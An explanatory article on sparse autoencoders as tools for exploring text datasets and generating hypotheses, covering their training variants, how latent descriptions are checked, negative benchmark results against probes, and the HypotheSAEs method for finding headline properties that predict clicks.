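# Sparse autoencoders as tools for exploring datasets and generating hypotheses

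## How does a sparse autoencoder turn a text into readable features?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that converts a language model's numerical representation of a text into a short list of active features. A person can describe most of these features in a few words, such as "the text mentions surprise", "the speaker attacks tax cuts for the rich" or "the chatbot refuses a request". Interpretability researchers first applied SAEs to language models to study what happens inside the models. More recently, some of the same researchers, along with social scientists, have used SAEs to study the texts themselves, by exploring datasets and generating hypotheses about them.

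Analysts often need such a tool because they have more text than they can read and don't know what to look for in it. They might have two hundred thousand restaurant reviews, the speeches from two years of Congress, or a few thousand answers from a new chatbot, and want to know what is in them or what sets the popular ones apart. If they knew which properties to look for, they could count keywords or pay for a language model to check every text.

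### Why the raw numbers are hard to read

An embedding model turns a whole text into a dense embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) whose position reflects the text's meaning, so two complaints about cold food lie close together even if they share no words. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which several SAE methods for data analysis use as their starting point, produces 1,536 numbers per text. A computer can compare these vectors quickly, and a regression can often predict an outcome from them, but people can't tell what any individual number means.

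A language model's representation of a text is similar but finer-grained. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for each token at each layer. These vectors are the model's activations, and each entry is the output of one neuron. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), which argues for SAEs as instruments of discovery, cites a decade of work showing that token vectors carry a great deal of meaning. For instance, a simple linear transformation recovers a word's part of speech or what a pronoun refers to. But individual neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated concepts. A single concept also involves many neurons.

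The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, on which, in the words of *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), "a limited number of neurons encode a much larger number of concepts". Each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations and not to a single neuron, and an activation $x$ is approximately a sum of a few such directions:

$$x \approx x_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

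Here $d_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, the coefficient $f_i(x) \ge 0$ is how strongly the concept is present, and $x_0$ is a constant. There are many more directions than neurons, so the directions overlap. This does limited harm because any one text contains few of the concepts. A restaurant review, for example, is rarely also about medieval history.

Whether language models really work this way throughout matters more for explaining the models than for analyzing data. The analyst needs features that track properties of texts, and it matters little whether the language model itself uses them.

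### The network and its training

An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input through a narrow middle layer and learns to reconstruct the input from the compressed version. An SAE also learns to reconstruct its input, but its middle layer can be wider than the input, and only a few of that layer's units can be active for any one input. The idea, as Peng and colleagues explain it, is that a whole dataset may span many concepts while a single sentence contains very few.

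Each unit of the middle layer is a latent. In the standard form, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, an encoder computes the latents' activations $z$ from an input vector $x$, and a decoder computes a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ from $z$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

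If $x$ has $D$ entries and there are $M$ latents, $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a table of $M \times D$ numbers and $W_{\text{dec}}$ one of $D \times M$. The $b$ terms are constant offsets. ReLU replaces negative values by zero. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ measures how much of one feature the input contains, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction which that latent adds to the reconstruction. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

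$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the input and its copy. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the activations, so every active latent increases the loss; a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer of them active. Researchers don't specify which concepts to find. The network has to rebuild thousands of vectors from a few parts each, and parts that recur across many texts are useful for this.

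The L1 penalty has two drawbacks. It shrinks all activations towards zero, including those that ought to be large, and it controls the number of active latents only indirectly, so that a researcher has to try many values of $\lambda$ to reach the desired number. Gao and colleagues therefore adopted an older alternative, TopK. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest activations, sets the rest to zero, and trains on the reconstruction loss alone:

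$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

With the same number of active latents, this reconstructed the input better than the ReLU version did. In large SAEs, many latents stop activating during training and never recover. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die this way. They then initialised the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a second loss term, which trains the dead latents on the error left by the active ones. In their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations, only 7% of latents were dead.

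The goal is to find meaningful latents, which good reconstruction does not guarantee. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could give each possible input its own latent and reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent, while revealing no structure. Whether the latents of a real SAE mean anything therefore has to be checked separately.

TopK also forces every input to use the same number of latents, which is odd for a method that has to handle both "Closed on Mondays" and a page of close argument. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed the rule: during training the encoder takes a batch of $n$ inputs and keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations in the batch as a whole. An invented example shows the difference. Take three restaurant reviews, an SAE with five latents, and $k = 2$. Before any selection the encoder gives these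 values:

| Review | Poor service | Praise for food | Low prices | Plans to return | Exclamation mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The waiter forgot our drinks." | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "Superb tacos, cheap too. We'll be back!" | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| "Good soup, rude waiter." | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

TopK keeps the two largest values in each row. It therefore marks the first review as faintly praising the food, although the review doesn't praise it, and drops the latent for the customer's plan to return from the second. BatchTopK keeps the six largest values in the whole table (0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5), which leaves one active latent for the first review, three for the second and two for the third.

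After training, a text's features should not depend on which other texts share its batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the selection with a fixed threshold, which is the average of each batch's smallest surviving activation over many batches. If the table above were the only batch, the threshold would be 0.5. BatchTopK reconstructed activations from two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, better than TopK did, and the number of active latents ranged from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether people find BatchTopK's latents easier to read, but they expect them to be about as readable as TopK's because the two designs are so similar.

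The decoder's half of the work also fits into the example. Suppose that the embeddings had only three entries, that the offsets are zero, and that the decoder has learnt the direction (0.8, −0.6, 0) for poor service and (0, 0.6, 0.8) for praise of the food. The third review has activations 0.6 and 0.5 on these latents, so its reconstruction is

$$0.6\,(0.8, -0.6, 0) + 0.5\,(0, 0.6, 0.8) = (0.48, -0.06, 0.40)$$

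If the true embedding was (0.50, −0.10, 0.40), the reconstruction loss is $0.02^2 + 0.04^2 = 0.002$. The middle entry is close to zero because the complaint lowers it and the praise raises it by nearly as much, so someone who read that entry alone would conclude that the review contained neither.

### Small SAEs on whole texts, large SAEs on tokens

For data analysis researchers have built SAE features in two quite different ways, and the choice affects nearly everything an analyst can find.

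One way is to train a small SAE on embeddings of the dataset under study. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) does this in HypotheSAEs, a method for finding properties of texts that predict an outcome such as clicks or ratings. The method computes one embedding per text and trains a TopK SAE on these embeddings. The SAE's size differs by dataset. It has 1,024 latents, of which 32 are active per text, for 200,000 Yelp restaurant reviews, and 4,096 latents for 114,000 excerpts from speeches in Congress. Larger SAEs have more specific features. On restaurant reviews, a very small SAE may have one latent for any mention of price, while one twice as large has separate latents for high and low prices.

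In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use a much smaller SAE to study preference data, in which a rater picks one of two responses to a prompt. They subtract the embedding of one response from that of the other and train a BatchTopK SAE on the differences. It has 32 latents, four of them active on average. They also drop the ReLU so that activations can be negative. A positive value means the first response has more of the property, a negative value means the second has more, and zero means the two do not differ. When they kept the ReLU, zero could mean either no difference or a difference in the other direction, and the SAE learned the same concept twice, once for each response.

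The textbook SAE is wider than its input, but this one has only 32 latents for a vector of 1,536 numbers. The empirical justification is that two answers to the same prompt differ in a small number of ways, and that additional latents mostly repeat existing ones. Some additional latents do capture new features, however. On the Community Alignment dataset, an SAE with 32 latents yielded 24 distinct features with reliable descriptions, while one with 128 yielded 72. The larger SAE also makes the analyst sort through more duplicates, and Movva and colleagues call the choice of size a judgement call.

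The other way is to use an existing SAE. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) run each text through a reader model, a language model used only for its activations, which need not have written the text. They use Llama 3.3 70B and an SAE with 65,536 latents that takes its input from layer 50. The interpretability company Goodfire trained the SAE on a million chatbot conversations. Each token has its own set of SAE activations, so they combine these into one set per document by max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest activation on any token. If the latent for rudeness reaches 3.1 on "rude", 0.4 on "waiter" and zero elsewhere, the document's entry for that latent is 3.1. The result is an SAE embedding, a vector with one entry per latent. For many purposes, they reduce each entry to a yes or no.

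Max-pooling preserves the signal from a property that appears in only one phrase of a long text, whereas averaging over tokens would dilute it. But max-pooling discards how often and where the property occurs. It also makes latents more likely to register in long documents, since each extra token is another chance to activate. For example, a latent that activates by accident on one token in 10,000 would appear in about 1% of 100-token texts and about 18% of 2,000-token texts. Comparisons between short and long texts therefore need to account for length.

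Token-level features can capture properties that a dense embedding may leave out. Jiang and colleagues tested this on 10,000 chatbot responses by training a classifier for each latent to predict, from a response's dense embedding, whether the latent was active. Latents for renewable energy or musical artists were comparatively easy to predict, while those for web addresses, colours in programming code or a model's knowledge cutoff date were hard, although their descriptions were about as accurate. This is some evidence that dense embeddings may lose very specific and very generic properties, which an SAE trained on those embeddings could not recover. However, latents for mathematical formulas were also hard to predict, so the pattern has exceptions, and a better classifier might do better.

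The small SAE gives a vocabulary that fits the dataset, and it takes little compute: one embedding per text, a short training run, and descriptions for only the latents that prove interesting. However, it needs enough texts to learn from, and if an analyst trains separate SAEs on two corpora, their features don't correspond. A ready-made SAE works on a handful of documents, and its latents keep the same meaning across datasets. But it requires running a 70-billion-parameter model over every text, and the access that Jiang and colleagues had limited texts to 2,048 tokens.

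A fixed vocabulary can also have gaps. Jiang and colleagues repeated their tests with SAEs on the much smaller reader model Gemma 2 2B. In one version with about 16,000 latents, no description mentioned Croatian or Slavic, so they could not use it to find a group of Croatian texts they had planted in the data. Even for the large SAE, only 61,521 of the 65,536 latents came with descriptions, perhaps because Goodfire had removed many features it considered harmful. If so, the SAE is less useful for finding harmful content.

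A larger reader model does not obviously help. Jiang and colleagues compared SAEs on Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters by checking how well the latents matched their descriptions. The larger model's latents matched better on chatbot responses, which resemble the SAE's training data, but not on biology abstracts or the Pile, a mixed collection of web, academic and other texts. In a search task with the Gemma models, the number of latents mattered more than the reader's size.

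A ready-made SAE also has a statistical advantage. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which proposes such features for economics, treats the SAE's original training on an outside corpus as the step that generated the hypotheses. Because that step didn't use the analyst's own texts, they remain available for testing. An analyst who trains an SAE on the dataset itself has to set some texts aside for testing, as HypotheSAEs does.

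### Writing and checking the descriptions

So far, a latent is just a column of numbers. A person could find out what each of 32 latents responds to by reading the texts that activate it most, but with 65,536 latents a language model has to do it. Jiang and colleagues give a model ten random texts that activate the latent, with the activating tokens marked, and ten that do not, and ask for the most specific property that the first group has and the second lacks. The answer, a short phrase, becomes the latent's description. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models and tools, found that language models write descriptions similar to those that people write. It estimated that describing 1.5 million latents for GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

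The choice of contrasting texts shapes the description. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026), which extends HypotheSAEs, compares strongly activating texts with texts that have zero activation. In HypotheSAEs itself, Movva and colleagues use contrasting texts that activate the latent weakly. These texts nearly have the property, so the model has to describe more precisely what separates them from the strong examples. With random contrasting texts, "complains about the service" may be enough to tell the groups apart even when the latent responds only to complaints about a wrong bill.

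A plausible description of a feature can still be wrong. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier scoring method gave a high score to the explanation that the feature activates on every "stop", even though this also includes many cases where it doesn't activate.

Two standard measures separate these kinds of error. Give the description to an LLM judge, a language model that marks whether each text has the stated property. Precision is the share of the texts marked by the judge on which the latent is in fact active. Recall is the share of the texts with an active latent that the judge marks. "Every stop" has high recall and low precision. F1 combines the two in their harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low:

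$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Fidelity is how closely a judge's labels based on a latent's description match the latent's activations. HypotheSAEs measures it as the F1 score on 100 strongly activating texts (the positives) and 100 weakly activating ones, and keeps the highest-scoring of several candidate descriptions. If the judge marks 90 of the 200 texts as matching a description, and 72 of those are strongly activating, precision is 72/90 = 0.80, recall is 72/100 = 0.72, and F1 is about 0.76.

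Testing a description on a balanced sample can overstate its precision when the latent is rarely active. Suppose a judge marks 80% of the texts on which a latent is active and 5% of those on which it is not. With 100 texts of each kind, precision is 80/85, or 0.94. In a corpus of 10,000 texts where the latent is active on 1%, the same judge marks 80 texts correctly and 495 wrongly, and precision falls to 0.14. HypotheSAEs uses weakly activating texts, which are harder to classify than random ones, and this lowers its scores. Jiang and colleagues avoid the base-rate problem by having the judge read every document in their test sets, at greater expense. Fidelity scores from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, even when both report F1.

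F1 does not suit preference pairs, because their activations have a sign. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva and colleagues ask the judge which response has more of the property, code the answers as +1, −1 or 0, and compute the Pearson correlation with the latent's activation over 300 pairs. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means no linear relationship. They stress that a score can be low because the latent has no clear meaning, the description is poor, or the judge is unreliable.

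Other measures apply when an analyst uses latents to predict an outcome, such as clicks, the speaker's party or a rating. This outcome is called the target. For a target with two values, the usual score is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If the target is party, for example, AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen Republican speech a higher score for being Republican than a randomly chosen Democratic one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, so an AUC of 0.7 is two fifths of the way from chance to perfect.

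Because SAEs supply many candidate features at once, some will look promising by chance. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real relationship, and researchers conventionally accept a finding when its p-value is below 0.05. With 20 independent tests and no real relationships, the chance of at least one such finding is about 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 tests each p-value must be below 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false finding to at most 5%, but some real, weak relationships will fail the test.

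Movva and colleagues apply the correction to the descriptions themselves and discard every latent whose fidelity is not significantly different from zero. They also tested whether the SAE was needed by running other features through the same steps on seven preference datasets. Mean fidelity was 0.33 for the SAE's latents, 0.20 for the 32 embedding dimensions that vary most, and 0.13 for the first 32 principal components, which are the directions along which the embeddings vary most. On average, 19.6 of the 32 latents had a reliable description, compared with 12.7 of the embedding dimensions and 4.9 of the principal components. The SAE made the embeddings more readable, but more than a third of its latents still had no description that an analyst could use.

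## Why might a method that loses to simple classifiers still be good at discovery?

In 2025 several groups of interpretability researchers tested whether SAEs do anything better than simpler methods. They used tasks that can be scored, mainly detecting a concept in a text and making a language model write about one. SAEs mostly lost, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its work on them. Peng and colleagues reply that all these tasks start from a concept someone has already named, whereas an analyst exploring a dataset needs a method that finds the concepts.

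### The negative results

Researchers usually detect a concept inside a language model with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations for labelled examples. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, with probes on SAE latents computed from the same activations. They assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples, then fitted a logistic regression on them, which converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. The baselines were logistic regression and four other standard classifiers, all trained on the raw activations.

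If researchers try many SAEs and settings, some SAE probe will beat the baselines on a given test set by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose methods as a practitioner must, before seeing the test data. For each task, they selected the method that did best on validation data, once from the baselines alone and once from the baselines plus SAE probes, and compared the two choices on the test data. With ample, balanced data, an SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered average test AUC.

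The researchers had expected SAEs to help more when the data were poor, because a probe on a few meaningful latents is less able to fit chance patterns in the training set. So they cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. On average, SAEs gave no advantage in any of these conditions. SAE probes also often did worse on altered texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the prompts into French, because it did not activate on the French phrase.

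In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both detection and steering. Steering means altering a model's activations while it writes so that its output includes a chosen concept. They used two layers in each of two Gemma models and drew 500 concepts per layer from the published descriptions of SAE latents. A language model wrote example texts for every concept, including hard cases that use a related word in a different sense. An LLM judge rated each steered output from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

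| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |

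Difference in means is a very simple method that averages the activations on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the resulting direction. It beat both versions of the SAE at both tasks.

The gap between the two SAE rows matters for data analysis because it shows that a suitable latent usually existed, but the published descriptions often failed to identify it. Detection was poor when Wu and colleagues used the latent whose description had supplied the concept. When they instead used labelled examples to find the best latent, AUC rose to 0.917, about the same as word counts. They attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to the descriptions, which tend to name individual words and miss broader ideas.

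Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a task closer to safety work. They tried to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including ones disguised by jailbreaks (wording designed to get round a model's refusals). A linear probe on the activations had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and about 0.999 on new datasets with new jailbreaks. The best single latent did not even fit the training set. Probes on about 20 latents fitted the training set but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts.

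Because of this and the other negative results, the team decided to give fundamental SAE research lower priority. They speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs, and they no longer expected SAEs to transform interpretability. But they still wanted to use them to explore puzzling model behaviour, and they counted generating hypotheses about text datasets among the "signs of life". Two of them, Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda, later co-wrote *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*.

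### Why an SAE should lose at detection

An SAE computes its latents $z$ from the activations $x$ using a fixed function $g$, so $z = g(x)$. Any classifier $c$ of the latents is therefore also a classifier of the activations, $c(g(x))$, so the best possible classifier of $x$ is at least as accurate as the best possible classifier of $z$. The best classifier of $x$ will be more accurate if the SAE has discarded relevant information, and SAEs do discard some information because they reconstruct their input imperfectly.

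Smith and colleagues measured this loss by training one linear probe on the activations and another on the SAE's reconstruction of them. The second probe's AUC was only 0.0018 lower than the first's on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on the new ones. Even after they trained the SAE further on chatbot conversations, the gap on new prompts was still 0.039.

The argument about the best possible classifier doesn't rule out a practical benefit from SAEs, because a real probe learns from limited examples and can do better with a few well-chosen inputs than with thousands of raw ones. Researchers tested for this benefit with scarce and noisy data and did not find it. One likely reason is that training fixes an SAE's directions before anyone names a concept, whereas a probe fits its direction to the concept and can combine many weak signals. A concept such as "harmful intent" may well be a combination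 of such signals.

Steering is different because a prompt does not work by reading activations. Peng and colleagues point out that developers train language models to follow instructions, and "mention the Golden Gate Bridge" is an easy instruction.

### Concepts as inputs and as outputs

Peng and colleagues observe that in detection and steering the concept is an input to the task. For example, someone decides to look for basketball players, and the method searches for them. In discovery the concept is an output. An analyst asks what predicts clicks on a headline, and the method has to produce the concept "surprise". Peng and colleagues call input concepts known and output concepts unknown. An unknown concept can be as familiar as surprise, as long as the analyst could not have said beforehand that it predicted clicks.

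A probe may predict clicks better than an SAE, but it does little to answer the analyst's question. It combines everything that raises or lowers clicks into one direction, which the analyst can't break down into a list of concepts. An SAE gives up some accuracy but produces a list of separate, mostly readable candidates, from which the analyst keeps the ones related to clicks. Wu and colleagues had noticed the same asymmetry, since the supervised methods that did better than SAEs in *AxBench* must be given the concepts in advance.

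Peng and colleagues add that the analyst can check a discovered concept without the SAE. Once the candidate concept is put into words, such as "expresses surprise", an LLM judge can label every headline for it, and the analyst can compare clicks using those labels instead of the latent's activations.

A latent can be a poor detector of a concept and still help reveal the concept's effect. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 headlines express surprise, and that readers click on 6% of those and 4% of the rest. A latent for surprise is active on only 400 of the 1,000, so it misses 60% of them, and it is also active on 50 headlines without surprise. If its errors are unrelated to clicks, the click rate is about 5.8% where it is active and 4.1% where it is not, a difference large enough to draw attention to the latent. The judge then marks all 1,000 headlines that express surprise, and comparing their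 click rate with that of the rest gives the true gap of two percentage points.

The check protects the analyst from false findings but can't recover missed ones. If no latent tracks a concept, nobody proposes it. If a latent tracks the concept but has a bad description, the judge tests the wrong hypothesis and the analyst discards a real pattern. The weaknesses in the negative results therefore affect discovery too, though less severely. The *AxBench* gap between 0.695 and 0.917 suggests that bad descriptions are common, at least in that published set. An analyst with bilingual data might also learn about "living room" only in the English texts.

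### Does the known/unknown line sort the results?

It sorts the early ones well. Later work has produced results on both sides that don't fit.

The clearest exception is unlearning, the removal of specified knowledge from a trained model. An early SAE method did worse than methods that retrain the model's weights, and Peng and colleagues list this result with the other failures on known concepts. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) reversed it. Its method finds latents that are much more active on papers with bioweapon-related content than on general text, and suppresses them only when an unusually large share of a prompt's tokens activates them.

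On multiple-choice biosecurity questions that the original model answered correctly in every ordering of the options, the new SAE method reduced accuracy to 29.64%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The best retraining method left accuracy at 50.00%, and the earlier SAE method left it at 59.22%. With the new method, the model kept 99.34% of its accuracy on a similar set of general questions. The SAE method therefore outperformed the alternatives tested, even though the concept was known in advance. However, none of those alternatives was a plain probe that recognises such prompts and blocks them, and that comparison would be useful given the probing results.

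The steering results have also improved. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguished latents that reflect a model's input from latents that influence its output. They amplified each latent on a neutral prompt and checked whether its associated words became more likely. After they dropped latents with little effect, SAE steering on the larger Gemma model scored 0.546 at one layer and 0.470 at another, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in *AxBench*.

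Part of that gain did not come from the selection. When Arad and colleagues repeated the *AxBench* test without dropping any latents, they already got 0.293 and 0.387, perhaps because they had sampled different instructions or because the LLM judge is unstable. Prompting still scored much higher, at about 1.07.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched latents to the tags that Stack Exchange users give their posts, then steered with the 50 best matches. On several forums this came close to LoRA, though again not to prompting. Choosing the latents well is still an open problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that steering with the latents most strongly correlated with the desired behaviour does not work best.

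These gains are real, but they challenge Peng and colleagues less than they appear to, because dropping weak latents or keeping the 50 best matches restricts the test to concepts the SAE handles well. A user looking for a particular concept may find it isn't among them. Arad and colleagues also found that latents rarely both reflect the input and influence the output. Analyzing texts requires latents that reflect the input, so a poor steering score is weak evidence against a latent's usefulness for data analysis.

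Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs to look for faults in their datasets, which is a search for unknown concepts. In a dataset for telling AI-written text from human text, they found a highly predictive latent that activated mainly on punctuation. This led them to notice that the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space.

The researchers then ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and again found punctuation where it scored highest. This simple baseline matched the SAE at discovery, although they already knew what they were looking for. They also acknowledge that a probe exposes only its single most relevant, coarse feature, while an SAE can separate many. Smith and colleagues found a similar fault in their own data with an SAE and were not sure they would have noticed it with probes alone.

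So the distinction between known and unknown concepts describes a tendency. Peng and colleagues anticipate this objection and accept much of it. They don't rule out success with known concepts, and they mention encouraging results, especially where cost matters. They also discuss the view that the important problems, such as steering, all involve known concepts, so success at discovery is no reason to put more effort into SAEs. They respond with open questions, such as what information from court hearings judges use in bail decisions and which recorded symptoms predict a patient's outcome. Benchmarks won't settle this disagreement because it is about priorities.

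### What an SAE has to beat at discovery

Even a perfectly sharp distinction between detection and discovery would show only that the negative results leave open how good SAEs are at discovery. They could be mediocre at that too. To find out, researchers have to compare SAEs with other methods that produce concepts, and the comparison with each plausible alternative tests a different part of the procedure.

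A topic model, which groups words that tend to occur in the same documents, takes little compute and is familiar to social scientists. If it finds equally good patterns, the language model's representations add nothing. To test the SAE itself, researchers can describe the dimensions of an embedding directly and leave every other step unchanged. When Movva and colleagues did this on preference data, the SAE's latents were easier to describe than the embedding's dimensions, but that does not show the resulting findings are better.

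Comparing an SAE with a language model that reads a sample of the texts and proposes patterns tests whether the SAE is needed at all. The language model is probably the hardest alternative to beat in the long run. It can read only so many texts at once and may miss faint statistical patterns, but each new generation of models is better at the task, so an SAE that beats an old model may not beat a newer one. The results on dataset faults suggest also comparing the SAE with a probe whose highest-scoring texts someone inspects.

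A fair comparison gives every method the same number of proposals, has the same judge mark each proposed concept in texts that no method has seen, and counts how many of the proposed relationships are confirmed there. Without the limit, a method with thousands of latents could score highest just by making more proposals. This count doesn't detect patterns that every method missed, so researchers can also plant a pattern in a dataset and see which methods recover it.

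Peng and colleagues report that HypotheSAEs produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, short word sequences, embeddings without an SAE and a prompted language model, and that human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. This is direct evidence about discovery, which the known/unknown argument does not provide. But they were testing their own method, and early SAE results have been misleading before. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, SAEs repeatedly looked promising at first, but the improvements disappeared once the researchers "tried hard to find a strong baseline method".

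## How can SAE features suggest what predicts an outcome?

HypotheSAEs, which looks for properties of texts that predict a target, is one of the two positive results on which Peng and colleagues base their case for SAEs as tools of discovery. Movva and colleagues designed it to avoid the limits of two older approaches. A language model can take in only a few labelled examples at a time, and a neural network trained on the whole dataset to predict the target has units that are hard to describe. HypotheSAEs uses a regression to search the whole dataset for predictive latents, then uses a language model to describe the few that the regression picks.

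### One hypothesis from start to finish

The website Upworthy tested several headlines for the same article by showing each visitor one at random and counting clicks. From each of 14,128 such tests, Movva and colleagues took the headlines with the highest and lowest click rates and put the two in random order. The target is 1 if the first headline had the higher click rate and 0 if the second did. They used about 8,800 pairs for training and 1,000 for choosing settings, and held out 4,400 for the final test. They also made sure that no headline appeared in both the training and the held-out data, since Upworthy sometimes reused headlines across tests.

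The first step is to train a TopK SAE on the embeddings of individual headlines, without the click data. The latents therefore reflect whatever varies among headlines, whether or not it affects clicks. For this dataset, Movva and colleagues trained one SAE with 256 latents and another with 32, then pooled the latents because a mixture of specific and general features predicted clicks better on the validation data. One of the 288 latents activates strongly on a headline about an injured dog's rescue that ends "What They Found Was A Big Surprise", but only weakly on one suggesting that the reader's choice of cable package may be an illusion.

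The second step is to find the latents that predict the target. Because the headlines come in pairs, Movva and colleagues subtract the second headline's activations from the first's. They then fit a lasso, a regression with an L1 penalty on its coefficients:

$$\min_{\beta}\; \frac{1}{N}\lVert y - Z\beta \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert_1$$

Here $y$ lists the $N$ targets, $Z$ has one row per text (or pair) and one column per latent, and $\beta$ has one coefficient per latent. For a yes-or-no target such as this one, the logistic regression loss replaces the squared error. The penalty sets the coefficients of weak predictors to zero, which removes those latents from the list. To get $H$ hypotheses, the program searches for a value of $\lambda$ that leaves exactly $H$ nonzero coefficients.

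Suppose that four latents are uncorrelated with one another, that all variables have mean 0 and variance 1, and that the latents' correlations with the target are 0.12, −0.10, 0.07 and 0.03. The squared-error version of the lasso computes each coefficient by moving the correlation towards zero by $\lambda/2$, stopping at zero. If $\lambda$ is 0.16, the coefficients are 0.04, −0.02, 0 and 0, so the lasso keeps only the first two latents. Keeping three would require a $\lambda$ between 0.06 and 0.14. Real latents overlap, and when two carry nearly the same information, the lasso tends to keep only one.

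The latent for surprise was among those kept on the headlines with $H = 20$. The third step is to describe it. GPT-4o proposed three candidate descriptions, each from a different sample of ten strongly and ten weakly activating headlines. GPT-4o-mini judged their fidelity, and the highest-scoring candidate was "includes a reference to being surprised, shocked, or unprepared".

The last step tests the hypotheses on held-out headlines. According to the code page for *HypotheSAEs*, this test uses only the descriptions. The judge marks every headline for all 20 properties, and a single regression predicts the winner from all the marks. A hypothesis counts as significant if its coefficient differs from zero after the Bonferroni correction for 20 tests. Since the regression includes the other 19 properties, a hypothesis that merely repeats another will usually fail.

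The hypothesis about surprise passed the test. Headlines with this property won about 16 percentage points more often than headlines without it. But surprise alone predicts the winner with an AUC of only 0.56, and all 20 hypotheses together reach 0.69. A hypothesis about photographs and other images showed a larger difference, 26 points, but its AUC was only 0.51, presumably because few headlines mention images.

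### How much of the prediction survives the description?

The regression selects a latent, but the hypothesis is a sentence, and the two never match perfectly. Movva and colleagues give a bound on how much can go wrong between them. Let $Z$ be 1 when the latent is active on a text and 0 otherwise, let $\hat{Z}$ be 1 when the text has the described property, and let the target $Y$ lie between 0 and 1. The separation score is the difference in the average target between texts with and without the feature:

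$$S(Z) = \big|\,E[Y \mid Z = 1] - E[Y \mid Z = 0]\,\big|$$

$S(\hat{Z})$ is the same quantity for the description. The fidelity gap depends on the worse of the description's precision and recall:

$$\delta = \frac{1 - \min\{\text{precision}, \text{recall}\}}{\min\{\Pr[\hat{Z} = 0],\, \Pr[Z = 0]\}}$$

Proposition 3.1 of their paper states that

$$\big|\,S(\hat{Z}) - S(Z)\,\big| \le \delta$$

If a latent is close to the target and its description is close to the latent, the description can't be too far from the target. This is called a triangle inequality for hypothesis generation.

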